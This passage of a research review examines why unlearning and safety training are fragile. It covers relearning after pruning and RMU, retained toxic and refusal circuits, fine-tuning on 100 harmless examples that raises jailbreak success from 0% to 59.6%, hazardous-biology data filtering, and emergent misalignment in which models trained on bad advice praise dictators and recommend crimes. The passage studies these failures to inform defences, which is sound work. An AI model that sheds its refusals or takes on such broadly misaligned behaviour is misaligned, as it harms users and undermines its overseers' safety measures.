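Chen, Hsieh and colleagues made this comparison with the two pruning methods on Llama-3.2-1B. During relearning, extraction strength rose by 0.144 in the model pruned with Selective Pruning (displacement 120) and by 0.049 in the one pruned with Forget-Retain Pruning (displacement 123). But utility before relearning was 0.499 for the first model and 0.366 for the second, so the second may have relearned less partly because it was more damaged.

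They also compared models with similar utility. With 10% of the data forgotten and utility around 0.52, extraction strength rose by 0.156 after Forget-Retain Pruning and by 0.304 after RMU, so lower utility doesn't explain all of pruning's advantage. However, no test matched the models on both distance and utility.

Forget-Retain Pruning substantially lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's general knowledge score, from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it only to 78.2%. Pruning also slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. After ten passes over the forgotten and retained text, Llama-3.2-1B had an extraction strength of 0.75 with pruning, 0.82 with negative preference optimization, and nearly 1 with RMU. A model that had never seen the forgotten answers reached 0.37 after the same training.

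The learning rate also mattered a great deal here. Starting from the same RMU weights, one pass with AdamW raised extraction strength from 0.035 to 0.047 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and to 0.461 at twice that rate. A model's displacement from the original therefore isn't enough to predict how much one pass of training will recover. Distance may still play a role, because smaller steps move the weights less.

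### Moving the weights while keeping the outputs

*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) increases the distance without necessarily removing anything. The method is meant to protect the privacy of forgotten images from an attacker who has the model from before and after unlearning. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives roughly the gradient of the forgotten data, which can reveal what was in it. WARP hides this signal by making additional changes to the weights.

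One version uses the rescaling freedom that Dinh and colleagues described. It gives every neuron a positive number τ and multiplies the weight from neuron a to neuron b by τ_b/τ_a.

The main version preserves outputs only approximately. It moves each layer's weights in directions that barely change the layer's outputs on the retained images, choosing moves that increase distance and shrink the gradients on the forgotten images. Outputs on other images can change.

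Both versions made privacy attacks less successful. In one test, an attacker with access to the weights tried to tell forgotten images from images the network had never seen. For one unlearning method, WARP lowered the attacker's score from 0.659 to 0.533, where 0.5 is chance. The rescaling version also made reconstructions of forgotten images less accurate. Maheri and colleagues then gave the attacker knowledge of the rescaling method and let it search for the rescaling factors. This helped the attacker when the factors were all close to 1 but not when they varied widely.

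These results show that the distance between weights can hide what changed. But Maheri and colleagues did not test relearning, and privacy tests can miss that risk. In a simple test by Siddiqui and colleagues, an attacker trying to identify the images forgotten with SCRUB was 51.6% accurate, close to chance, yet SCRUB still allowed almost complete relearning.

The case for distance also has a gap, because rescaling can move a network farther from its original weights while bringing it closer to other weights with the unwanted knowledge. In the earlier two-weight example, the unwanted behaviour appeared when a × b reached 2. Suppose the original network had a = 1 and b = 2, and unlearning lowered b to 1. Rescaling to a = 10 and b = 0.1 then increases the distance from the original weights from 1 unit to 9.2, but brings the unwanted behaviour within 0.1 units.

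Siddiqui and colleagues and Chen, Hsieh and colleagues measured the distance to the original model, but the proximity explanation is about the distance to the nearest weights with the old behaviour. The distance to the original is only an upper limit on the distance to those weights, so a model can be far from the original and still be close to other unsafe weights. If the measured distance fails to predict relearning, that counts against the measure more than against the explanation.

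Rescaling changes the curvature of the loss, as SpecDef does, so it could still slow relearning or speed it up. If WARP hindered relearning, a test would have to separate the effect of the changed curvature from that of the added distance.

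## Pretraining circuits that safety training leaves in place

Several models trained to forget certain knowledge recovered much of it after a single pass of further training, perhaps because they had never lost it. If fine-tuning only has to reconnect a circuit the model kept, a model that never formed the circuit should resist fine-tuning much longer than one that stopped using it.

### A thin wrapper over old abilities

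In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) developed this idea with tasks simple enough to trace inside a network. They pretrained a small language model to count letters in strings, and in one version 99.9% of the counting tasks were about the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b in strings that always contained one more b than a. The model could answer correctly by counting a and adding one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of addition a "wrapper", meaning a small change on top of an ability that stays the same.

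Deleting 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. A simple classifier could also still recover the number of a's from the model's internal activations. Both results were clearest when the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the classifier recovered the count less accurately, so how much of an ability survives depends partly on the learning rate.

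The researchers then trained the models to count a again. Models pretrained on plenty of b needed 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model, pretrained to count b instead of a, took 4,500 steps at the higher learning rate. The shortcut models fit the wrapper idea best, but their retained ability reduced the number of steps by only about a third.

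Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this last step, the comparison model, which had seen no twists in pretraining, put them in 12% of its stories. Two of the six fine-tuned models also started at 12%, but the other four still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, which gave them a head start.

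| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both suppressed models relearned faster, but the comparison model had caught up by 3,000 steps. The samples were probably tiny, since all but one of the paper's percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on 16 stories. If so, the gap at 30 steps is only two to four stories. The training loss is better evidence. In the suppressed models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison model never reached.

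### Toxic vectors that stay in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for retained mechanisms in GPT-2 medium, a language model with 24 layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block that computes

output = σ(x · k₁) v₁ + σ(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Here x is the model's internal state at that point, σ is an activation function, and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. The better x matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value vector the block adds to the state.

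The researchers trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal state, then picked the 128 value vectors that pointed most strongly in the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these made insults or swear words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's state lowered a toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

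Next they trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. DPO raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every component, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original. Many small changes in earlier layers had together moved the internal state away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons fired less.

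Multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten made them fire again and raised toxicity to 0.458, which shows that the toxic vectors still worked. The model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The toxicity score matches the original GPT-2's, but this doesn't mean that the edit exactly reversed the preference training, because the same edit would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

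This experiment also fits the proximity explanation. Preference training moved the weights so little that the original toxic model is still very close. Because Lee, Bai and colleagues edited the weights by hand, the result doesn't show how quickly gradient descent would reconnect the toxic neurons. They suggest that DPO makes small changes spread across the weights because, unlike the fine-tuning that Jain and colleagues studied, it penalizes departures from the original model. But that penalty acts on the model's outputs, so it would limit changes to the weights only indirectly.

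### Unlearning that hides the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found a similar pattern in unlearning. They estimated each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A positive influence means the neuron makes the answer more likely, so erasing the knowledge should shrink the positive influences. In Llama-3.2-3B, most unlearning methods instead increased the negative influences by more than they reduced the positive ones, which hid the answer but left the neurons that produced it largely in place.

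Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten questions also raised accuracy on the others from zero to between 18% and 68%, depending on the unlearning method. Training on 1,000 harmless Alpaca examples raised it to between 14% and 33%. Random guessing gives about 33% on this test, so the Alpaca results may only mean that the models had stopped avoiding the right answers.

Yang and colleagues then added a penalty on any growth in negative influence. When they used gradient difference to unlearn and then retrained on a tenth of the questions, accuracy was 15% with the penalty and 48% without it. Because the penalty targets the inhibitors directly, this result supports the idea that hidden knowledge is easier to relearn. However, the penalty may also have changed how far the weights moved.

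### The route from a harmful request to a refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* applies the idea to refusals. In the paper, "routing" is the step from the model's internal representation of a harmful request to a refusal or an answer. The model learns the representation in pretraining, and safety training connects it to refusal.

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, which brought its attack success rate to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, which took 25 updates with their settings, and the attack success rate rose to 59.6%. The 11.2-fold rise in sensitivity mentioned earlier occurred in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes a feed-forward block's result back into the internal state.

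The researchers applied the model's final output step to the internal state after each layer. They then compared the scores of words that typically open a refusal with those of words that open a compliant answer. In the safe model, refusal words scored higher by the last layer. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

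The researchers also copied internal states from one model into the other, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the safe model's last-layer state restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words, and the reverse copy made the safe model prefer compliance. They conclude that the last layer controls whether the model refuses or complies. However, the model does little more after that layer than turn the state into word scores, so copying the state has to reproduce nearly all of the other model's output, wherever in the model the change occurred.

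Copying states from the earlier layers restored less, which suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers shifted even a safe state towards compliance. But each copy replaced the state at only one position, so some of the compliance could have come from the rest of the prompt.

The same 25 updates also damaged more than routing, lowering the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%, from 63.1% to 47.2%. After LoRA training on the same examples, the model scored 65.3% on MMLU, and the attack success rate rose only to 11.0%.

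### Whether refusal circuits survive too

Refusals were as easy to restore as they had been to remove. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to reduce the attack success rate to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, it took 50. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. In a model given extra safety training on only 256 examples, the phrase lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%.

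*When Safety Routing Breaks* takes this as a sign that the internal representations behind refusals were intact. The refusal phrase is weak evidence, because Qi and colleagues got a similar drop in Llama-2-7B before it had any safety training. Pretraining alone can teach a model to continue a refusal. The recovery from ten examples would be stronger evidence if a model with no earlier safety training needed many more examples. Jain and colleagues made this kind of comparison for plot twists. *When Safety Routing Breaks* checked the repaired models' usefulness with multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, which can't show whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

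In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) use loss measurements to argue that safety behaviour survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly and compared each model's loss on 330 harmful requests before and after. The two sets of losses had correlations of 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for other kinds of data. They also mapped the loss around the weights of a Llama-3 model and found that fine-tuning changed the pattern of curvature by 1.46% for harmful requests and by 20.37% for Alpaca data.

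But these correlations can stay high even when a model refuses less often. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with LoRA, the correlation was 0.995, yet the share of harmful responses rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. The 330 test items are requests without answers, so the loss probably reflects how well both models predict the wording of a harmful request.

Bach and colleagues then used curvature to repair the fine-tuned models. Their update is

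weight change = H⁻¹ × ∇L_harmful

where ∇L_harmful is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, and H is the Hessian of the loss on data the model should still handle well. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives long steps where the task loss is flat and short ones where it is steep. If the harmful gradient is 1 in two directions, and the task loss has a curvature of 100 in one and 1 in the other, the update moves the weights by 0.01 and 1. The full Hessian would be far too large to compute, so the researchers trained only LoRA adapters and approximated H for those.

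The repair reduced harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.4% to zero in Llama-2-7B. Llama-3.1-8B's loss on Dolly rose only from 1.2 to 1.3. But the repaired model was less robust than the original. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with four tokens that were not a refusal, it complied with 63.0% of harmful requests, compared with 47.4% before fine-tuning and 78.4% after fine-tuning without the repair.

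These results show that safe weights are easy to reach from the fine-tuned ones, but not that an old refusal circuit survived. The method trains directly against harmful examples, so it could have created a new way of avoiding them.

### Keeping biology out of pretraining

A stronger test is to stop a circuit from forming. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to hazardous biology. Their strongest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

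The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on those same 24,453 documents. They trained for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, in batches of 16 at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, for more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences.

Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text gave an even clearer contrast. It quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful text, but didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores. The retained-circuit account predicts this, since harmless data can reconnect a suppressed mechanism but can't supply missing facts.

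O'Brien and colleagues tried to measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868 questions. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

### The filtered model fine-tuned on test questions

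Rosati and colleagues later included the strongly filtered model in their learning-rate sweep, where it held out for a much shorter time.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Biology documents | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions |
| Batch size | 16 | 6 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ or 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Test | Questions screened for shortcuts | 255 other WMDP-Bio questions |
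| Result | Resisted for 10,000 steps | 47.6% after 510 steps at 10⁻⁵; 61.8% after about 126 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The learning rate affects the results within the second test, but it can't explain why the two tests' results differ, because 2 × 10⁻⁵ lies between the rates that Rosati and colleagues used. The training data is a more likely reason. In 126 steps of six questions each, the model saw 756 questions, less than one pass over the training set. That is too few to teach a field of biology, but it may be enough to teach the test's format.

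Shortcuts could account for the whole result at 10⁻⁵. O'Brien and colleagues' screening removed about 400 of roughly 1,270 questions, or 32%. A model that answered all of the removed questions correctly from the choices alone and guessed among four answers on the rest would score 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.25, or 49%, slightly more than the filtered model's 47.6%. To reach 61.8%, it would also have to answer about 44% of the remaining questions correctly, which would require weaker shortcuts, general biology or facts learned from the training questions.

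An unsuccessful experiment in *Deep Ignorance* also suggests that the scores can rise without new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on deliberately false text about biology, and the models' scores often went up. False text can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that it helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests.

The filtered model's resistance is more impressive given its starting score. It began at 40.8%, closer to the 60% threshold than the unlearned models, which began at 20% to 34%. Yet at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it needed about 126 steps to reach the threshold, while they needed 20 to 66. This is what one would expect if the unlearned models had kept knowledge that the filtered model never had.

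However, the unlearned models were versions of Llama-3, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their own models as less capable than other open models of similar size. A fairer comparison would use the unfiltered version of the same model, but Rosati and colleagues give no step counts for it. They note that it learns only at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and above, so the filtered model's low score at 10⁻⁵ may partly reflect a rate barely high enough for this kind of model.

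The two runs had similar limits on how far the weights could move, so distance doesn't clearly distinguish them. By the earlier estimate for AdamW, the run that passed 60% (126 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵) could move the weights by at most about 235 units, and the run that stayed below 60% (510 steps at 10⁻⁵) by at most about 212.

### A shorter distance and a steeper gradient

A retained circuit could speed up fine-tuning under either explanation, as a network with two weights shows. Let c be the strength of a circuit and g the strength of its connection to the output, so the unsafe behaviour has strength g × c. Training minimizes ½(1 − gc)², which has the slopes

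slope along g = −(1 − gc) × c

slope along c = −(1 − gc) × g

If safety training has only disconnected the circuit, g is near 0 and c is 1, so the slope along g is close to −1. If the circuit is missing too, both weights and both slopes are near 0. The table shows how long plain gradient descent takes to raise g × c to 0.9 at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Circuit | Starting g | Starting c | Steps | Displacement |
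|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 0.01 | 1 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Missing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 59 | 1.3 |
| Missing more completely | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 107 | 1.3 |

The retained circuit reduces both the distance to unsafe weights and the number of steps needed to reach them. Removing the circuit more completely nearly doubles the steps again but adds almost no distance, so the extra steps come from the flatter slope.

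AdamW would shrink the difference, because it takes steps of similar length whatever the slope. If g and c moved by equal amounts at every step, the missing circuit would take only about 1.7 times as many steps as the retained one, mostly because it has farther to go. This example also leaves out the many weights in a real mechanism that have to change in a coordinated way.

The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports the idea that retained circuits make relearning fast. It doesn't show whether the shorter distance from the filtered models to weights that contain the biology matters more than the steeper gradients along the way, because they measured neither.

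### Missing knowledge and missing refusals

A filtered model lacks knowledge of a subject, but it may still respond to questions about it. It can also use information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a biology paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

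Filtering seems to work less well against general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that a filter can keep out precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, whereas toxicity or a willingness to comply requires no precise knowledge.

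Developers can filter a body of knowledge out of a model, but compliance would be especially hard to filter out because a model answers harmful requests with many of the same abilities it uses for harmless ones. Removing its general ability to comply would make it useless as an assistant. Fine-tuning could probably remove a filtered model's refusals as quickly as any other model's, even if its answers then lacked the dangerous details. A test that only looks for refusal phrases would count those answers as successful attacks.

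## Why training on one kind of bad advice produces broad misbehaviour

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to misbehave on every subject. Both solutions fit the training data, which contains only medical questions. Ordinary fine-tuning often produces the broad solution, a result known as emergent misalignment. Researchers can also train the narrow solution from the same starting weights and check whether the broad one is closer to those weights.

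*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the first experiments, from 2025, in which models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to unrelated questions. Their answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a larger set of 48. The misbehaviour mostly didn't appear when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

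Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got a stronger effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Their small models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of answers were coherent. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with only 0.5 billion weights.

### Forcing a model to learn the narrow solution

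Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When they added good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned with bad medical advice making up only a sixth of the data. Diluting the bad advice 1 to 12 removed the broad misbehaviour, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

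What worked was a penalty on changing the model's behaviour outside medicine:

loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

For the second term, GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as matching questions and answers in other fields. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. In one setup, the best value of λ was a million.

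With smaller values, the model sometimes still learned the broad solution. It seemed to misbehave only on medical questions, but it became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight change it had learned. They therefore used only models that still misbehaved narrowly after this scaling.

### Size, noise and continued training

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad solutions in three setups, all acting on layer 24. Two used LoRA adapters of different sizes, and the third used a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal state.

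They called a solution efficient if it reached a low training loss with a small change. To measure this, they multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss at each length. The broad solution reached a lower loss in every setup, even when both solutions were scaled to their best lengths, and its best length was typically shorter.

To measure stability, they mixed each learned change x with noise y in a perpendicular direction:

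x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

At ε = 0.6, this gives 0.8x + 0.6y, which has the same length as x if y is as long as x. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three setups. But this test isn't independent of the first, because a longer change also gets more noise. If the narrow change were 1.5 times as long and the curvature were the same, noise would raise its loss about 2.25 times as much.

Finally, the researchers removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vectors and the adapters reverted to the broad solution.

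The length of the change measures proximity, and continued training measures reachability. The noise test measures how sharply the loss rises around each solution, which is closer to curvature than to proximity or reachability. The broad solution does better on all three, so these results can't show whether training arrives at it because it is closer or because the gradient leads there.

### Why the closer solution can also be the easier one

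A small example shows why the two measures tend to agree. Suppose fine-tuning can change a weight b, which affects answers on every subject, and a weight m, which affects only medical answers. The change in medical answers is 3b + m, the change in other answers is 3b, and training minimizes ½(3 − 3b − m)².

Starting from zero, plain gradient descent moves b three times as fast as m and stops at b = 0.9 and m = 0.3, which is 0.95 units from the start. At that point, other answers have changed 90% as much as medical ones. The purely narrow solution, b = 0 and m = 3, is 3 units away. Because b has more influence than m, the broad solution is closer and the loss falls faster towards it. AdamW would move b and m by similar amounts, so other answers would change about 75% as much as medical ones.

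In this example, the narrow solution fits the data perfectly, so training would stay there after the penalty was removed. The real narrow models moved, so they must have had some loss left to reduce. As a reader of the post pointed out, an extra penalty usually makes a model fit its training data less well. If the penalty in the example had held m at 2, gradient descent would make up 90% of the shortfall through b after the penalty was removed. The model would become partly broad, whereas the real ones reverted completely.

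In a discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggested why the narrow solution might keep a higher loss. A narrow model has to recognize medical questions before giving bad advice, and even rare mistakes can raise the training loss a lot. For example, if a broad model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.8, its average loss is 0.22. Suppose a narrow model gives that answer a probability of 0.95 on 95% of questions, but 0.001 on the 5% it fails to recognize as medical. Its average probability is higher, at 0.90, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.39. Another reader doubted that models would often fail to recognize medical questions, and the researchers had not tested the idea.

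### Directions the model already has

Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solutions changed the weights less than the narrow ones but changed the model's outputs about twice as much, as measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions. They suggest that misalignment lies along an unusually influential direction the model already has, but don't explain why pretraining would produce one.

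Nadaf looked for such directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, under instructions that described the speaker as reckless in one run and careful in the other. The differences in activations between the two runs pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. The average overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

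Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones left it at 27.5%. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can still learn the narrow solution when the broad one is blocked.

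Nadaf also measured curvature in weight space, along directions taken from the weight changes of models trained on bad advice. Total curvature along these directions was 6.9 times that along random ones, which fits the idea that small moves in these directions have large effects. However, the directions came from training that had changed the models' behaviour, so some excess over random directions is to be expected.

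The gradient at the start of training is less specific to bad data. Nadaf found that the first Adam step on insecure code made misaligned answers more likely, slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational framing did. But a step on harmless chat data pointed even more towards misaligned answers. The first gradient alone therefore can't explain why bad data leads to the broad solution and harmless data usually doesn't.

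Two other groups trace the effect to "personas", internal features that represent kinds of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a toxic persona feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models and searched a million documents from a pretraining collection for text related to such features. It found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories support the idea that the features come from pretraining, which resembles the retained-circuit account, but they don't prove that this text created the features. The origin of Nadaf's directions is also uncertain, because they came from a model that had already been through chat training.

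Different kinds of bad data also seem to move a model's weights to the same region. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changed the weights in similar ways, and that interpolating between the fine-tuned models produced models that were still harmful.

### Replications in larger and smaller models

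In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, met this standard in both of their runs, and three more met it in one. Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, affected all 12 models, though some test questions were about safety and harm.

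Broad misalignment also appeared earlier with medical advice than with insecure code. The affected insecure-code models had learned 93% of the task, on average, before it became detectable. With medical advice, it appeared about 39% of the way through, and stopping training early enough to avoid it meant losing much of what the model had learned.

A simple proximity account does not easily explain the code result, because training should reach a closer broad solution first. The result looks more like the reversion that Soligo and colleagues saw, in which training reached a narrow solution and then left it. But a broad change could have been present earlier and been too small to be statistically significant.

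Lowering the learning rate to 3% of the default when training GPT-4o on insecure code removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of task performance. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that gentler schedules helped only by reducing learning. In that paper, with at least 200 test questions, the largest improvement in alignment without a higher training loss was about 2 to 5 points out of 100. Those runs trained Qwen2.5-32B on financial advice, where the narrow and broad solutions may be harder to separate than for code.

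Another possible objection is that the bad advice might carry traces of a harmful character, because language models wrote most of it, often under instructions to be subtly harmful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and even the most upvoted ones caused some.

### Is the narrow solution really hard to learn?

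Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found an easier way to get a mostly narrow model. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice, with one run per row.

| Training | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% |
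| With a KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| With 5% random harmless examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| With 5% selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

Their KL penalty also reduced the bad medical advice because they applied it to the medical training data itself, whereas Soligo and colleagues applied theirs to other subjects. They selected examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. Adding these examples raises the loss of the broad solution, so training is less likely to reach it. A competing solution with a lower loss may therefore hinder narrow learning more than distance does.

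These results are hard to reconcile with those of Soligo and colleagues, who mixed in good advice without success. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigated similar disagreements using the 7- and 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models. It attributes much of the gap to the standard test, because longer prompts substantially changed how misaligned the models appeared.

Other measurements are fragile too. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, further training on risky advice could misalign the model again. Nadaf, using the same model, did not reproduce the original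 contrast between insecure and educational code. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

### Erosion of earlier safety training

Giordani (2025) proposes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's existing alignment instead of teaching it a broad harmful character. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, as models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. However, those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

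Erosion by fine-tuning in general can't be the whole explanation, because the content of the data matters. When Nadaf trained on a mixture of four subjects, bad data led to misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a matched amount of harmless data. Both accounts could still be partly right if bad data erodes alignment faster because it pushes along directions the model already uses for harmful characters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, describes the cause as still contested.

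### Broad misbehaviour and refusals

Emergent misalignment is also different from the loss of refusals. To test for it, researchers usually ask a model harmless questions and check for harmful answers, which doesn't give an attack success rate. Rao and colleagues tried StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment, even though their models answered harmless questions badly. Comparing narrow and broad solutions therefore helps explain what kind of unsafe model results from training, but it doesn't measure how many steps it takes to remove refusals or how far the weights must move before refusals fail.
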